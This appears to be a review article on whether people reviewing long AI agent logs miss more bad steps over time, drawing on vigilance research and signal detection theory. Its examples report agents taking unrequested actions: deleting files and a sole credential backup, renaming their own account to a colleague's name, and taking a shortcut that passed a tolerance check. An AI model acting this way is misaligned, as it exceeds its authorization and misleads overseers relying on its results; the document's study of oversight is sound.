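# Vigilance decrement when people review long AI agent trajectories

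## Agent trajectories and what counts as a missed step

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a command line, in a loop. The model picks an action, the tool returns a result, and the model picks its next action from the text so far, which now includes that result. A trajectory, also called a trace or log, is the ordered record of the agent's actions, the tool outputs and any reasoning the agent wrote down during one task. Companies and researchers ask people to read trajectories and catch the bad steps.

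Most steps in a long agent trajectory are fine, so the reviewer is looking for rare events. Laboratory research since the 1940s has found that people doing this kind of work often detect fewer of the events as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Whether it also affects people reviewing agent trajectories is an open question. No published study appears to have tracked a reviewer's detection rate over the length of a long trajectory, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of work. Applying that evidence requires defining what the reviewer looks at and what counts as a miss.

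### A ten-step example

Suppose someone in a small office tells an agent to add up what the office paid Harlow Print in March and put the total in the budget sheet. The agent can use the shared drive and the sheet. Its trajectory has ten steps, where a step is one action and its result.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the drive for "Harlow Printing" | Nothing found |
| 2 | Search for "Harlow" | A folder with 14 files, five of them from March |
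| 3 | Open the first two March files | Invoices for £420 and £310 |
| 4 | Open the next two | An invoice for £275 and a credit note for £190 |
| 5 | Open the last one | An invoice for £640 |
| 6 | Add the five amounts | £1,835 |
| 7 | Open the budget sheet and find the March row | Row found |
| 8 | Enter 1,835 | Saved |
| 9 | Delete the nine files from other months, with the remark that the folder is cluttered | Nine files deleted |
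| 10 | Tell the user that the March total is in the sheet | Message delivered |

Step 6 is a wrong step, meaning that the agent tried to do what the user asked but made a mistake. A credit note records money that the printer gave back, so the agent should have subtracted the £190 to get the right total of £1,455. Step 9 is an unrequested step, meaning that the agent did something the user hadn't asked for or allowed. It deleted the files correctly, but nobody wanted them deleted. In step 8 the agent put a false figure in the sheet, but this only carried forward the mistake from step 6, so step 8 counts as good. The example therefore has two bad steps and eight good ones.

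Steps 6 and 9 are hard to catch for different reasons. The line for step 6 looks normal, and a reviewer will object only if they remember from step 4 that one of the documents was a credit note. A reviewer can catch step 9 from its own line if they still remember the original request.

Real logs contain the same mixture, with more filler. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a released log in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository and then copy the repository. The agent opened the user administration page and, without being asked to, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log has 201 events and 98 agent actions. Only two of those actions,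 the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, and a reviewer needed to find both.

The Harlow log is also clearer than most. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logs that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep on a developer's machine include the reasoning only in encrypted form, so a reviewer of those logs might see the deletion at step 9 but not the remark about clutter. What the user asked for can also be unclear, because agent software inserts reminders and scheduled prompts into the record under the same "user" label as the person's own messages. In the deployed sessions used in *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote 74.8% of the messages labelled "user" in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, another agent. A reviewer who assumes that every "user" message is an instruction from the user will miss some unrequested steps.

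### What makes a step bad

A reviewer checks a step against the facts to see whether it is wrong, and against the user's instructions to see whether it was unrequested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats unrequested actions as a problem of authorization, separate from ability. One of its tests asks an agent to tidy a directory containing two pieces of trash, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products tested destroyed the backup.

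Under their definition, the action must lie outside what the request explicitly or implicitly authorized, and it must either change something or read from a place that the researchers had listed in advance as sensitive. Step 9 in the Harlow log meets both conditions.

How often agents take actions nobody requested depends heavily on the product. Across about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found such actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found them in 19.51% of its tasks. Both studies used scenarios designed to tempt agents into overstepping, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary office work. They are also percentages of runs, and the percentage of individual steps that are bad, which matters to a reviewer reading a log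 line by line, must be much smaller.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 agent trajectories for testing whether a reader can spot safety failures, uses finer categories. Its annotators ask five questions about a risky step, in a fixed order. Did the user authorize it? Could the system support it? Do the agent's factual claims match the evidence? Did the agent carry out the required checks first? Did it keep track of what had already happened? A failure on the first question is an unrequested step, as when a user asks for a comparison of hotels and the agent books one. Failures on the other four are wrong steps, such as quoting a price of $90 when the tool returned $120, or reporting an email as sent after the sending failed.

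Many steps look wrong but are harmless. Step 1 of the Harlow log, for example, found nothing but did no damage. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call surface oddities such as repeated tool calls "anomalies" and reserve "error" for a deviation that helps to cause the final failure. Their 100 failed runs contain 253 anomalies and 391 errors, so a reviewer who flags everything odd will raise many false alarms.

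What counts as a missed step also depends on the reviewer's instructions. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers of failed web tasks marked the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowered the agent's chance of finishing. They did not mark harmless exploration. Under that instruction, a reviewer of the Harlow log would mark step 6 and stop. Step 9 would not meet the definition at all, because deleting old files does not make the March total harder to enter. Benchmarks that score only task completion also miss such side effects, and *SNARE* criticises them for crediting these as success.

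Even careful readers disagree about what a trajectory contains. Three annotators accepted or rejected each of 1,147 candidate trajectories for HINTBench, and they were unanimous on 816. Some apparent misses in a study of reviewers will therefore be disagreements with the reference labels.

### Watching, approving and reading afterwards

A person might encounter step 9 in one of three settings. Someone watching live sees the deletion on screen while the agent keeps working. Someone answering approval prompts sees the agent stop and ask for permission before the deletion, and can save the files by refusing. Someone reading the finished log learns of the deletion after the files are gone, but can take as long as they like and scroll back to step 4.

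Passi and Singh's primer *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, uses slightly different categories. It separates auditing after the run, monitoring during it (including approval checkpoints), and steering, which means setting the agent's limits and instructions beforehand. Steering gives a reviewer nothing to read. Approval checkpoints are worth separating from live watching because, unlike a live display, they show the reviewer where to look and require an answer.

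Live watching is the closest of the three to the classic vigilance experiments, because the agent sets the pace. In the log with the renamed account, the agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, about one every 13 seconds. A reader of the finished log decides how long each step stays in view. This difference matters a good deal for whether laboratory results carry over.

The finished log is the main case here, partly because so much agent work now happens with nobody watching. On GitHub, a developer can hand a task to a cloud agent and come back later to a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that only the log, and not the pull request, shows which files the agent read, which commands it executed and whether it ran the tests. They collected 635,886 cloud agent sessions from public repositories.

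Checking only the result can also lead to the wrong verdict. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compute the average speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's mean, so the output fell within tolerance and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

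Reading the record takes effort, however. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents and left 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would spend about half an hour reading them to check an answer consisting of two city names. Perhaps unsurprisingly, participants in the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors in agent traces.

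### How long trajectories are

Researchers measure trajectory length in different units. Zhu and colleagues define a step as one call to the language model plus the tool calls it produces. A step in their data contains 1.2 tool calls on average, so counting steps or tool calls gives similar answers. Yang and colleagues count events, each made up of a thought, an action and an observation. The figures below come from both groups' work, the other 2026 collections already mentioned, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from XLANG Lab and collaborators in which agents do long office and professional tasks on a desktop computer.

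| Source | Trajectories | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (HINTBench) | Synthetic and reconstructed runs for safety review | Mean 24.0 steps |
| Yang and colleagues | 35 failed runs on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks | Median 35 events, longest 250 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 real Claude Code and Codex sessions | Median 25 tool calls, mean 101 |
| Richards and colleagues | GitHub cloud-agent sessions | Mean 45.6 tool calls |
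| *TraceDance* | Deployed sessions | Mean 52.4 tool calls (Claude Code), 22.2 (OpenClaw) |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | Mean 318 tool calls |

The median and mean session lengths differ in Zhu and colleagues' data because a few sessions are very long. Half of the sessions have 25 tool calls or fewer, which someone could read in one sitting without much strain, but one in a hundred has more than 1,438. A decline in vigilance within a single log is therefore a concern mainly for the longest sessions. However, a reviewer who reads forty 25-call logs in an afternoon has also gone through a thousand steps, and time on task (the minutes of continuous review since the session began or since the last break) does not reset with each new log.

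Agent trajectories seem to be getting longer, chiefly because people give agents bigger jobs. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the first version, and the number of agent steps has risen from about 30 to more than 300. Conversations with users also make trajectories longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user kept sending a coding agent corrections and further requirements, and one of the longest trajectories had 27 user messages and over 1,000 agent steps.

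Some of the length comes from wasted steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every part of a task but took more than 50 steps that served none of them. The logs that most need checking may also be the most padded. None of these collections follows the same workload over several years, though, so the evidence that trajectories are getting longer comes mostly from comparing older tests with newer ones.

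### Hits, false alarms and the reluctance to flag

Once someone has decided which steps are bad, a bad step that the reviewer flags counts as a hit, a bad step they pass over counts as a miss, and a good step they flag counts as a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of bad steps flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of good steps flagged. A reviewer who flags steps 1 and 9 of the Harlow log has one hit out of two bad steps, one false alarm out of eight good steps, and a miss at step 6.

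A reviewer's hit rate can fall because they have become worse at telling bad steps from good ones, or because they want more evidence before flagging a step, even though they can tell the two apart as well as before. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each step gives the reviewer some impression of badness, and that these impressions form one bell curve for good steps and another, higher on the scale, for bad steps. The reviewer flags any step whose impression falls above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. With a higher c, the reviewer flags fewer bad steps and fewer good ones.

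d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The formulas assume the two curves are equally wide.

If a review session has 2,000 steps and 20 of the 1,000 steps in each half are bad, the prevalence of bad steps is 2%, about the same as two consequential actions out of 98.

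| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 bad steps) | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms (of 980 good steps) | 30 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| d′ | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| c | 0.52 | 1.03 |

Misses have doubled from four to eight, mostly because the reviewer has become more reluctant to flag steps rather than less able to spot errors. Sensitivity (d′) has barely changed, while the criterion (c) has doubled. The change in criterion alone would have reduced hits from 16 to about 12.5, while the change in sensitivity alone would have reduced them to about 15.6.

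A pure loss of sensitivity would have left a different trail. To bring the hits down to 12 with the criterion fixed, d′ would have to drop to about 1.54, and the false alarms would rise from 30 to about 98. This is why a study that records only hits cannot say which of the two happened. (With twenty bad steps in each half, a difference of four hits could also easily be chance, and a real study would need many more.)

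The reviewer's flags, meanwhile, became more accurate, with 16 of 46 right in the first half and 12 of 22 in the second. A supervisor who checked only the flagged steps would conclude that the reviewer was improving.

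## What laboratory studies of vigilance found

### Mackworth's clock

Vigilance research began with a wartime radar problem. British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for hours, looking for the occasional blip that meant a German submarine. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948.

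Mackworth built a simplified stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Participants had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives a rate of 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one movement in a hundred was a double jump.

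The longest watch lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent between the first half-hour and the second, then declined only slightly in the later half-hours. Shalev describes the same pattern but calls the drop drastic, which seems a strong word for 10 percent.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. Some participants took a half-hour break between two half-hour watches, which restored their performance completely. Others waited for a telephone message during the two-hour watch. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. It's hard to say why, because the call both broke the monotony and encouraged them. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert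 at that point and to expect more signals. Shalev reports that the warning had no effect.

Other laboratories found the same kind of decline, though its size varied. The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%. In a 1958 experiment by McCormack, people also took longer to respond to the signals they detected as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and a pause brought their response times back down.

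Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to fit a single curve to 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found a small loss that developed quickly and was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as a jumping pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed to eye fatigue. If he was right, part of the decline on Mackworth's clock had little to do with attention, but he did not test this explanation. In a later analysis, Teichner found that at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes.

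Teichner also criticized the evidence. Many experimenters reported detection in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the decline. Participants got little practice. Few researchers had measured how well a fresh observer could detect the signal, and some participants did far better during the watch than in the preliminary test. He called the decline "more presumed than established". Experimenters have since found it many times, so there is now little doubt that it exists, but studies that use long blocks still provide little information about the first few minutes.

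### What makes the decline larger

The pace of events probably matters most. An event is anything the watcher has to check, whether or not it is a signal, so every movement of Mackworth's pointer was one. When events come faster, people detect fewer signals, take longer to detect them and show a steeper decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments that found the same effect when the share of signals was held constant, so it isn't just due to signals being a smaller share of a faster stream. Irregular timing also makes performance worse, because people can't rest between events if they don't know when the next one is coming.

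People also miss more signals when signals are rare. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), described in *The vigilance decrement*, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. People had fewer hits and fewer false alarms when these rows were rarer. Their criterion, or how much evidence they needed before reporting a signal, rose during the session, and it rose more at lower signal rates. Their average sensitivity across all the rates, or how well they could tell signals from non-signals, did not change. Early experience with a signal rate seems to have a lasting effect, since people who trained on frequent signals did better later, whatever rate they then faced.

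Detection declines more steeply over a session when signals are faint than when they are strong. Brief signals are also easier to miss, although extending them beyond about four seconds doesn't help further. When Corcoran and colleagues (1977) turned up the volume of the sounds halfway through a listening task, detection rose and stayed higher for the rest of the session instead of declining as usual.

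The effect of memory is more complicated. Parasuraman (1979) compared simultaneous tasks, in which everything needed for the judgement is present at once, with successive tasks, in which the watcher has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. In his simultaneous task, participants heard bursts of noise and listened for any that contained a tone. In his successive task, they heard a series of tones and listened for any that were slightly louder than usual. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, and he doubled the number of signals at the faster rate so that they made up the same share of the sounds. After each sound, participants gave one of four confidence ratings.

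Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the standard and the sounds came quickly. In a second experiment, which used lights instead of sounds, sensitivity again fell only in the successive task, where people had to remember the standard. Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies had found a similar pattern, although even the combination of a memory demand and a fast pace did not always reduce sensitivity.

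A reviewer checking the total at step 6 of the Harlow log faces something like a successive task, because the credit note appeared at step 4. Agents are slow by laboratory standards. The agent that renamed its own account took about 4.5 actions a minute, well below Parasuraman's slower rate of 15. But his participants judged single short sounds, while a reviewer has to read each step, so it isn't clear that the agent's lower rate makes the work less demanding.

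See and colleagues (1995) found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. They pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the leftover variation in the scores. The median result was 0.55 and the mean was 0.73, and the large majority of conditions showed a loss.

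They also separated sensory tasks, such as spotting a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use digits or other symbols. *The vigilance decrement* reports that a faster pace greatly increased the predicted loss in successive sensory tasks, from near zero to about 1.0. In successive cognitive tasks, the closest of these to reading a log, a faster pace went with a slightly smaller loss. Even those tasks were far simpler than log review. In a typical cognitive task of the period, people had to spot a blurry zero among other blurry digits.

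Experiments conflict on whether performance declines more on complex tasks. When Jerison (1963) had people monitor three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that practice may explain some of the conflict. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task almost automatically, and their performance then held steady. Performance declined only on tasks that still took deliberate effort.

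### Two modern tasks

Many newer attention tests are much shorter than Mackworth's, and two of them also reverse the participant's task. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which Robertson and colleagues introduced in 1997, single digits appear on a screen at a fixed pace, and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Mackworth's participants responded only to rare events, but SART participants respond to almost every digit, so a lapse shows up as a key press when they should have held back.

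*The vigilance decrement* reports that people who made more errors on the SART also reported more everyday slips of attention, and that their relatives reported more such slips when answering a questionnaire about them. Patients with traumatic brain injuries made more errors than other participants. However, Bedi and colleagues (2024) concluded that SART errors reflect too great a readiness to respond, as when someone sees the 3 clearly but presses the key out of habit. They also concluded that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the SART to be a good vigilance task.

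Each new digit in the SART also appears suddenly, which may draw a participant's wandering attention back to the screen. The gradual-onset continuous performance task, which Esterman and colleagues used in a 2013 study, avoids this by fading photographs of cities and mountains into one another, each taking a little under a second to replace the last. Participants press a key for every city but not for mountains, which make up about a tenth of the pictures. Because they press the key so often, researchers can track their attention from moment to moment. People tend to make more errors when their response times become erratic, so performance on this task fluctuates as well as declining.

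### Does sensitivity fall, or does the criterion rise?

Researchers began applying signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s, and their first results conflicted. Broadbent and Gregory (1963) concluded that people's criterion rose over a watch while their sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor (1963), whose participants looked for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, concluded that sensitivity fell.

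Neither result was decisive. *The vigilance decrement* notes that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study, so the study had no decrement to explain, although their 1965 follow-up also found no loss of sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor had good evidence that their participants had not merely become reluctant to respond, because they also found their loss of sensitivity in forced-choice tests, where participants must pick an option every time, however reluctant they are.

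For a while, the evidence favoured a stricter criterion over reduced sensitivity as the explanation for the decrement. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the research in 1977 and found that the criterion consistently became stricter over time. This change often explained the whole fall in hits, and where sensitivity did drop significantly, it dropped by about 20%. The analysis by See and colleagues then renewed support for reduced sensitivity as an explanation.

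People may also stop looking, a possibility Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. This is easy to mistake for the other two explanations. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier worked example skips a quarter of the steps in the second half but judges the rest exactly as before. Their hit rate falls from 80% to 60% and their false alarm rate from 3.1% to 2.3%, so d′ drops from 2.71 to 2.25 and c rises from 0.52 to 0.87. The reviewer seems less able to tell bad steps from good ones and more reluctant to flag them, even though their judgment of the steps they read hasn't changed.

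A rising criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but people who make almost no false alarms to begin with can hardly make fewer. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that this makes a rising criterion look like a loss of sensitivity, and that many modern vigilance tasks are short or easy enough to have this problem.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. A watcher with a true d′ of 4 becomes stricter, with c rising from 1 in the first half of a session to 2 in the second, so their hit rate falls from 84% to 50%. With 200 non-signals in each half, they should average less than one false alarm per half. But if their finger slips once in each half, giving a false alarm rate of 0.5% both times, the calculated d′ falls from 3.58 to 2.58, even though they can still tell signals from non-signals just as well as before.

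Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with a word task. Participants responded whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which are hard to confuse with animals. For the other group, they included creatures without four legs as lures, which appeared as often as the targets. The lures produced enough false alarms to measure properly. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When they compared only targets and lures, the criterion still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

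Thomson and colleagues concluded that the case for a loss of sensitivity had little factual basis. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to their theory and methods, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics on one point, that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier literature. But earlier researchers had also worried about false alarms. Teichner left d′ out of his 1972 analysis partly because vigilance experiments produced too few false alarms to estimate it reliably. In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson had advised researchers to use weaker signals and aim for false alarm rates above 2%.

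Replacing d′ with another measure of sensitivity doesn't necessarily help. Some researchers use A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Luna and colleagues (2018) and Feltmate and colleagues (2020) used it in tests where participants judged which way an arrow pointed and pressed a different key if the arrow was slightly out of place. A′ fell from about 0.926 to 0.905 in the first study and from 0.905 to 0.886 in the second. The drops were almost the same size, but only the second was statistically significant. McCarley and colleagues (2021) showed in simulations that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. So neither drop is good evidence that people became worse at seeing the displacement.

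McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the explanations more cleanly by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported a signal at each strength, early and late in the session. The resulting psychometric curve starts low for weak signals and climbs towards 100% for strong ones. If people lose sensitivity, the climb becomes shallower. If their criterion rises, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they sometimes stop paying attention, the top of the curve drops because they miss even obvious signals. The late curves showed all three changes.

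The case for a mixture is not settled, because Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) got a different result when they applied the same method to a large dataset from the arrow task. An earlier analysis of those data had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the new analysis found evidence for lapses of attention instead. On balance, a rising criterion is the best-supported part of the vigilance decrement, and at least some apparent losses of sensitivity come from lapses or from how researchers calculated sensitivity.

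### Declines within 5 to 15 minutes at work

Laboratory tasks are artificial, so evidence from actual jobs would be more persuasive. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) claim that performance deteriorates within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They add that effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, often exceed 0.70, and infer that time on task alone accounts for most of the variance in performance.

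The figures come from *The dangers of occupational vigilance* by Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026), a scoping review, or survey of the existing research on a topic. They found only twelve empirical studies and warn that this evidence relies heavily on laboratory simulations of these occupations. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker don't mention the simulations when they cite the figures.

The timing itself is plausible, since it fits Teichner's estimate that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Some demanding laboratory tasks produce a decline even sooner. Sharpe and colleagues cite declines in lifeguard surveillance after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers changed the size of the decline but did not remove it. However, these figures describe how soon performance begins to decline, and people may still be catching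 most signals at that point.

The inference about variance is wrong. Partial eta squared compares the variation due to one factor with that variation plus the error left over:

partial η² = variation due to time ÷ (variation due to time + error)

Vigilance studies normally test the same people early and late in a session, so the calculation leaves out stable differences between people, which may account for most of the variation in the data.

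| Watcher | Hit rate early | Hit rate late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92% |
| B | 80% | 67% |
| C | 65% | 62% |
| D | 50% | 37% |

On average, the watchers' hit rate falls by eight points. In sums of squares, the usual way of dividing up variation, differences between the watchers account for 2,600, time for 128 and the remaining error for 50. Partial eta squared is 128 ÷ (128 + 50), or 0.72, which would count among the large effects in the scoping review. But time accounts for less than 5% of the total variation (128 of 2,778), most of which comes from A being a much better watcher than D.

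A high partial eta squared doesn't mean that people missed many more signals, either. Halving every figure in the table would reduce the average fall to four points but leave partial eta squared at 0.72.

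## Why detection declines, and whether the causes apply to log reading

The case for expecting people to miss more bad steps as they work through a long log is an argument by analogy with laboratory watches:

1. In laboratory watches, people detect fewer rare signals as time on task increases.
2. The cause is a kind of demand or monotony that other tasks can share.
3. Reading a long agent trajectory shares it.

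Therefore, people reading long trajectories also detect fewer bad steps as time on task increases.

Experiments since Mackworth's clock support the first premise, but mainly for group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the usual curve, a steep early drop followed by a flatter stretch, describes groups, and that individuals rarely follow it. Some studies find no decline at all. So even if the argument holds, it applies to the average across many reviewers, and any one reviewer may differ.

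The second premise is harder to assess because psychologists disagree about why detection declines. They have proposed four main causes, and log reading might involve only some of them.

The reasoning also has a gap, because log reading could share the cause and still show no fall in detection if another feature, such as the freedom to stop or scroll back, cancels the effect. The third premise therefore has to be that log reading shares the cause and has nothing strong enough to offset it.

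### Four explanations of the decline

Resource depletion theory, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended in 2008, holds that detection declines because a vigilance task continuously uses people's limited attentional resources and gives them no chance to replenish them. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that the theory concerns specific executive processing resources closely linked to working memory, not willpower in general.

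Some evidence for this theory comes from reports that keeping watch is demanding. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe a substantial workload and cite studies in which people became more restless, tired and sleepy over a watch, and had more headaches. Hard mental work could explain these symptoms, but boredom can also make people restless and sleepy. Experiments that vary a task's difficulty give stronger evidence. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* used the SART, in which people press a key for every digit except a rare one. When task demands were high, people correctly held back their key press 59% of the time in the first quarter of the session and 50% in the last. When demands were low, the figure stayed between 64% and 67%.

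However, nobody has a good independent measure of the resource. If a drop in performance is the only sign that it has run out, the theory can't be proved wrong. One proposal is that the resource is the glucose available to active neurons, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention. They add that the brain's glycogen, a stored form of glucose, might have made up the shortfall.

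Another problem with the depletion theory is that it is meant to explain a loss of sensitivity (Fraulini et al., 2017), while the better-supported part of the decrement is a rising criterion. It isn't obvious why a person short of resources would want more evidence before reporting a signal.

Rewards are another problem for the theory. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Reteig and colleagues in which an unexpected payment after 60 minutes partly reversed the decline. Money shouldn't restore a supply that the task has used up. A defender could reply that people keep some of the supply in reserve and use it only when the reward is worth it. That may be true, but it makes the theory even harder to test.

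Underload theories assume the opposite, that watching demands too little, so people get bored, carry on mechanically, and start thinking about something else. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people reported more off-task thoughts as a task went on, and others in which people performed better once the task became more varied or engaging. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists how much a person's mind wanders among the things that affect the size of their decrement.

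The older underload theories blamed falling arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that they could not explain why people find keeping watch tiring and stressful. The paper considers the mind-wandering version better able to explain this. But the SART result is hard for that version to explain, because performance held steady in the less demanding condition, which should have given people's minds more room to wander. It's also unclear whether off-task thoughts cause errors when the two increase together, since people who are tired of a task may both do worse at it and daydream more.

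Some researchers combine the two ideas and argue that detection declines when demand is too low or too high, but not in between. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found this pattern but say other work has not always reproduced it.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, proposed a different combination, in which a person's attentional resources stay constant throughout the task. They argue that the mind wanders by default, and that keeping attention on the task requires executive control, roughly the ability to keep a goal in mind and act on it. In their account, this control weakens over time, so a growing share of attentional resources goes to unrelated thoughts.

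Luna and colleagues tested whether executive control and detection decline together. They reanalysed data from 617 people who had spent 33 minutes on the arrow task. The rare signal, a slightly displaced arrow, appeared in a fifth of the trials. In some of the others, the arrows on either side pointed the opposite way from the one people were judging. The researchers used the extra time and errors this caused to measure executive control.

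Executive control declined over the session. Hits fell more steeply among the third of participants whose control declined most than among the third whose control held up or improved, and a second dataset of 340 people showed the same difference. But hits also fell significantly in the group whose control had not declined, which the theory doesn't predict. Across participants, the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, so each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The true link could be stronger, because the measure of declining control was unreliable and this would shrink the correlation. Even so, Luna and colleagues concluded that something besides executive control must contribute to the decrement. They also cite an experiment by Satterfield and colleagues in which tiring people's executive control before a vigilance task made no difference to the decrement.

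The opportunity-cost model of Kurzban and colleagues (2013) also assumes constant resources. It was a general theory of mental effort, and psychologists have since applied it to vigilance. In this model, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against that of doing something else, and their attention shifts when the alternatives start to look better.

For example, suppose a reviewer reads 240 steps an hour, 2% of the steps are bad, the reviewer catches 80% of those, and each catch is worth £5. An hour of reading is then worth 240 × 0.02 × 0.8 × £5, or about £19. Suppose also that answering messages is worth £10 an hour at the start of the session and £25 an hour later, after more have piled up. The reviewer's attention should drift to the messages once answering them is worth more than reading, even though the reviewer can still read logs as well as at the start. If each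 catch were worth £10, an hour of reading would be worth about £38, and the reviewer should keep reading.

Reward experiments are the best evidence for this model. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that people's vigilance declined less when they expected money. Other evidence suggests that incentives have limited power. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards helped only briefly, and Sharpe and colleagues argue that motivation has a real but modest effect and can't reliably override the limits on attention. The model's main weakness is that researchers can't observe the costs and benefits people unconsciously assign, so they can always adjust their assumptions to fit the result, for example by supposing that a reward was too small.

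Nobody devised these theories with log reading in mind. The predictions below are inferences from what each theory takes the cause to be.

| Theory | If the reader pauses | If the reader skips | If the reader goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Detection recovers, provided the pause is a real rest | Resources last longer, but bad steps in the skipped part go unseen | The log takes over some of the work of memory, at the cost of extra effort |
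| Mind-wandering | Detection recovers if the pause breaks the monotony, but a reader who has drifted off may not think to pause | Skipping is most common in repetitive stretches | The reader goes back only after noticing the drift |
| Resource control | Detection recovers only if the pause restores executive control | Skipping increases as control weakens | Going back becomes rarer, because deciding to do it takes control |
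| Opportunity cost | Detection recovers if the reader deals with whatever was competing for attention | Skipping increases as other activities look more worthwhile | The reader keeps going back if a missed error would be costly enough |

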